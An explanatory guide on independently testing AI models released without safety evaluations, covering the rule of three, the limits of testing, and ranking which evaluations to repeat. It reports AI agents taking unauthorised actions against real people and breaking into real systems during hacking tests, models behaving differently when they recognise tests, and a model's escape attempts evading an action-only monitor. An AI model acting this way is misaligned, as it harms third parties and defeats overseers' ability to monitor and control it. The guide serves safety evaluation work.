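Running the missing test is more reliable than guessing whether the developer ran it, and one group can run it for everyone who has the model. Parv Mahajan and a co-author proposed this in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own safety results. They suggest that an existing organisation assign one to three people to build software that runs a standard set of tests as soon as a company releases a major model without a substantive system card. The team would then publish a report on the risks.

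The post suggests starting with four existing tools. ABC-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test cover biology, EVM-Bench covers attacks on blockchain programs, and Petri tests for misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. Together they would quickly check for some of the worst dangers, but they can't replace a developer's full set of tests.

The authors call cost the main obstacle, which they learned when they accidentally spent $6,000 running one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Four tests at that price would cost $24,000 per release, before salaries. GPT-5.2 Pro was exceptionally expensive to run, but most open-weight models would cost far less. The run also showed why such a team would be useful. Pro scored notably higher, and the authors could find no official safety result to compare with theirs.

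No existing service appears to do this for every undocumented release. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest in the number of models it has examined. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute had evaluated over 30 leading models in two years, including some open-source ones. But that report combines results into general trends, so a company can't use it to look up the model it has downloaded.

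Independent testing can also go wrong. AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking evaluations in August 2026 after AI agents with internet access acted against real people during a test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought the design of its tests before resuming most of the work around the start of October. A small company can safely ask a model a few hundred questions about biology, but it shouldn't give a model hacking tools and an internet connection without similar precautions.

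### What 300 clean trials show

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests that a recipient sends it, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would usually pass this test. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an estimate statisticians call the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 trials.

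The number three comes from a short calculation. If the model fails each trial with probability f, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The limit is the value of f at which this chance is 5%, and that value is approximately 3/n. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million similar requests |
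|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Treating these upper limits as estimates causes mistakes. If one model has passed 30 trials and another has passed 3,000, the second has a much lower limit but may not be safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent and that combining several limits exaggerates the risk.

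The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one trial repeated many times. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the recipient used. A model that refuses 300 blunt requests in English may still comply when the request is in Korean or the attacker is patient.

Two investigations of Anthropic's models show how much the setting matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing such an action at least once.

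The other investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), was a much broader search, covering about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. The company found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems, and no incidents of similar or worse severity that it hadn't already identified. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate for hacking tasks. But someone who picked 300 of those transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all four cases, and an earlier, narrower search by Anthropic did miss one. Choosing a setting where the model has an opportunity to misbehave helps a recipient more than running extra trials elsewhere.

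### What tests cannot recover

A recipient can't determine which data the developer filtered out, however many tests it runs, because the model may lack knowledge for other reasons. It also can't learn from testing the finished model which risks the developer considered. If the model is bad at deception, the developer may have trained it not to deceive, or may never have thought about deception. This matters when the recipient modifies the model, because a developer that studied the danger would know which changes might bring it back.

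Some evidence is available only to the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine copies of a model saved at different points during training. If a bad tendency rose sharply and then vanished, the developer may have removed it, or the model may have learned to hide it. A recipient has only the final copy, in which these two cases can look alike.

Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions is the hardest to find, because a tester has to guess the conditions. The developer has the same difficulty. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that there may be bad behaviour that appears only in particular situations (context-dependent misalignment) and is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

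### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better during a test because it has recognised the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one evaluation before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being tested. Other companies' models do this too. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

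A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit tried to measure when this awareness did affect behavior. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of the test appeared to be connected to a specific choice the model had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

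The rule of three can't correct for this. If a model recognises all 300 trials as tests, the 1% limit describes how often it fails in tests, and its failure rate in ordinary use could be much higher.

A recipient should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated AISI's hacking incident in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

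Recipients have an advantage over professional evaluators because they have access to ordinary work. A law firm can build its test from real client questions, with the names changed and a few harmful requests mixed in. A model will probably find this test harder to distinguish from normal use than a public benchmark, though the firm can't be sure the model hasn't recognized it as a test.

### Which steps to repeat first

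Few recipients can repeat every undocumented step. They can decide where to start as follows:

1. List the steps the developer should have carried out, using the safety framework that applied when it released the model. Developers sometimes change these documents without announcing it, so check an archived copy or the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, which logs such changes.
2. Read the linked documents, then ask the developer about each missing step and set a deadline. Two weeks is reasonable, since signatories of the EU's code of practice normally have that long to answer.
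3. Treat a step as not done if the developer doesn't answer, if its evidence concerns a different version, or if an undetected problem could cause severe harm. For less serious steps, use the formula with an optimistic and a pessimistic guess, and accept the step as done only if the chance is high both times.
4. For each step on the resulting list, multiply the chance that it was not done by the harm an undetected problem could cause. Divide by the cost of repeating the step, and start with the highest score.

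Suppose a company that sells laboratory equipment wants to use Tarn, unmodified, to answer customers' questions on its website. The model came without its omission record, and the developer hasn't replied. The company scores harm from 0 to 10 for its own product and estimates p and r from similar developers.

| Unknown step | p and r | Chance it was not done | Harm | Days to repeat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
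| Test knowledge of dangerous biology | 0.8 and 0.6 | 38% | 9 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Have outsiders attack the safeguards | 0.5 and 0.9 | 91% | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Test hacking ability | 0.7 and 0.3 | 38% | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tune for harm and repeat the tests | 0.3 and 0.8 | 92% | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The company treats all four steps as not done when it decides what Tarn may do, and uses the probabilities only to choose the order in which to do them. The biology test comes first, even though the developer probably ran it, because it is quick and some customers could do serious damage with Tarn's answers. The harmful fine-tuning test is the most likely to have been skipped, but it comes last because the company won't give customers the weights.

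The numbers are guesses, so the company should check whether other plausible guesses would change the order. If the chance that nobody ran the biology test were only 14%, that test would score 0.6 and still come first. The bottom two scores are too close for their order to mean much.

Data filtering isn't in the table because the company can't repeat it without retraining the model. The company should assume that Tarn has dangerous knowledge, even if its refusals keep that knowledge from showing, and limit what the model can do. For example, it could restrict Tarn to answering questions about the company's products and give it no tools.

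Monitoring would help, but it is a weaker substitute than it used to be. ifeng reported that in AISI's simulation with the weakest protections, 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only the model's actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused even though AISI had switched off its safeguards.

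When the budget runs out, the company should start its own omission record. For the hacking test, it could write: "The developer hasn't replied after two weeks, so we don't know whether it ran this test. We haven't run it. Tarn has no tools on our website. Run this test before giving it any."
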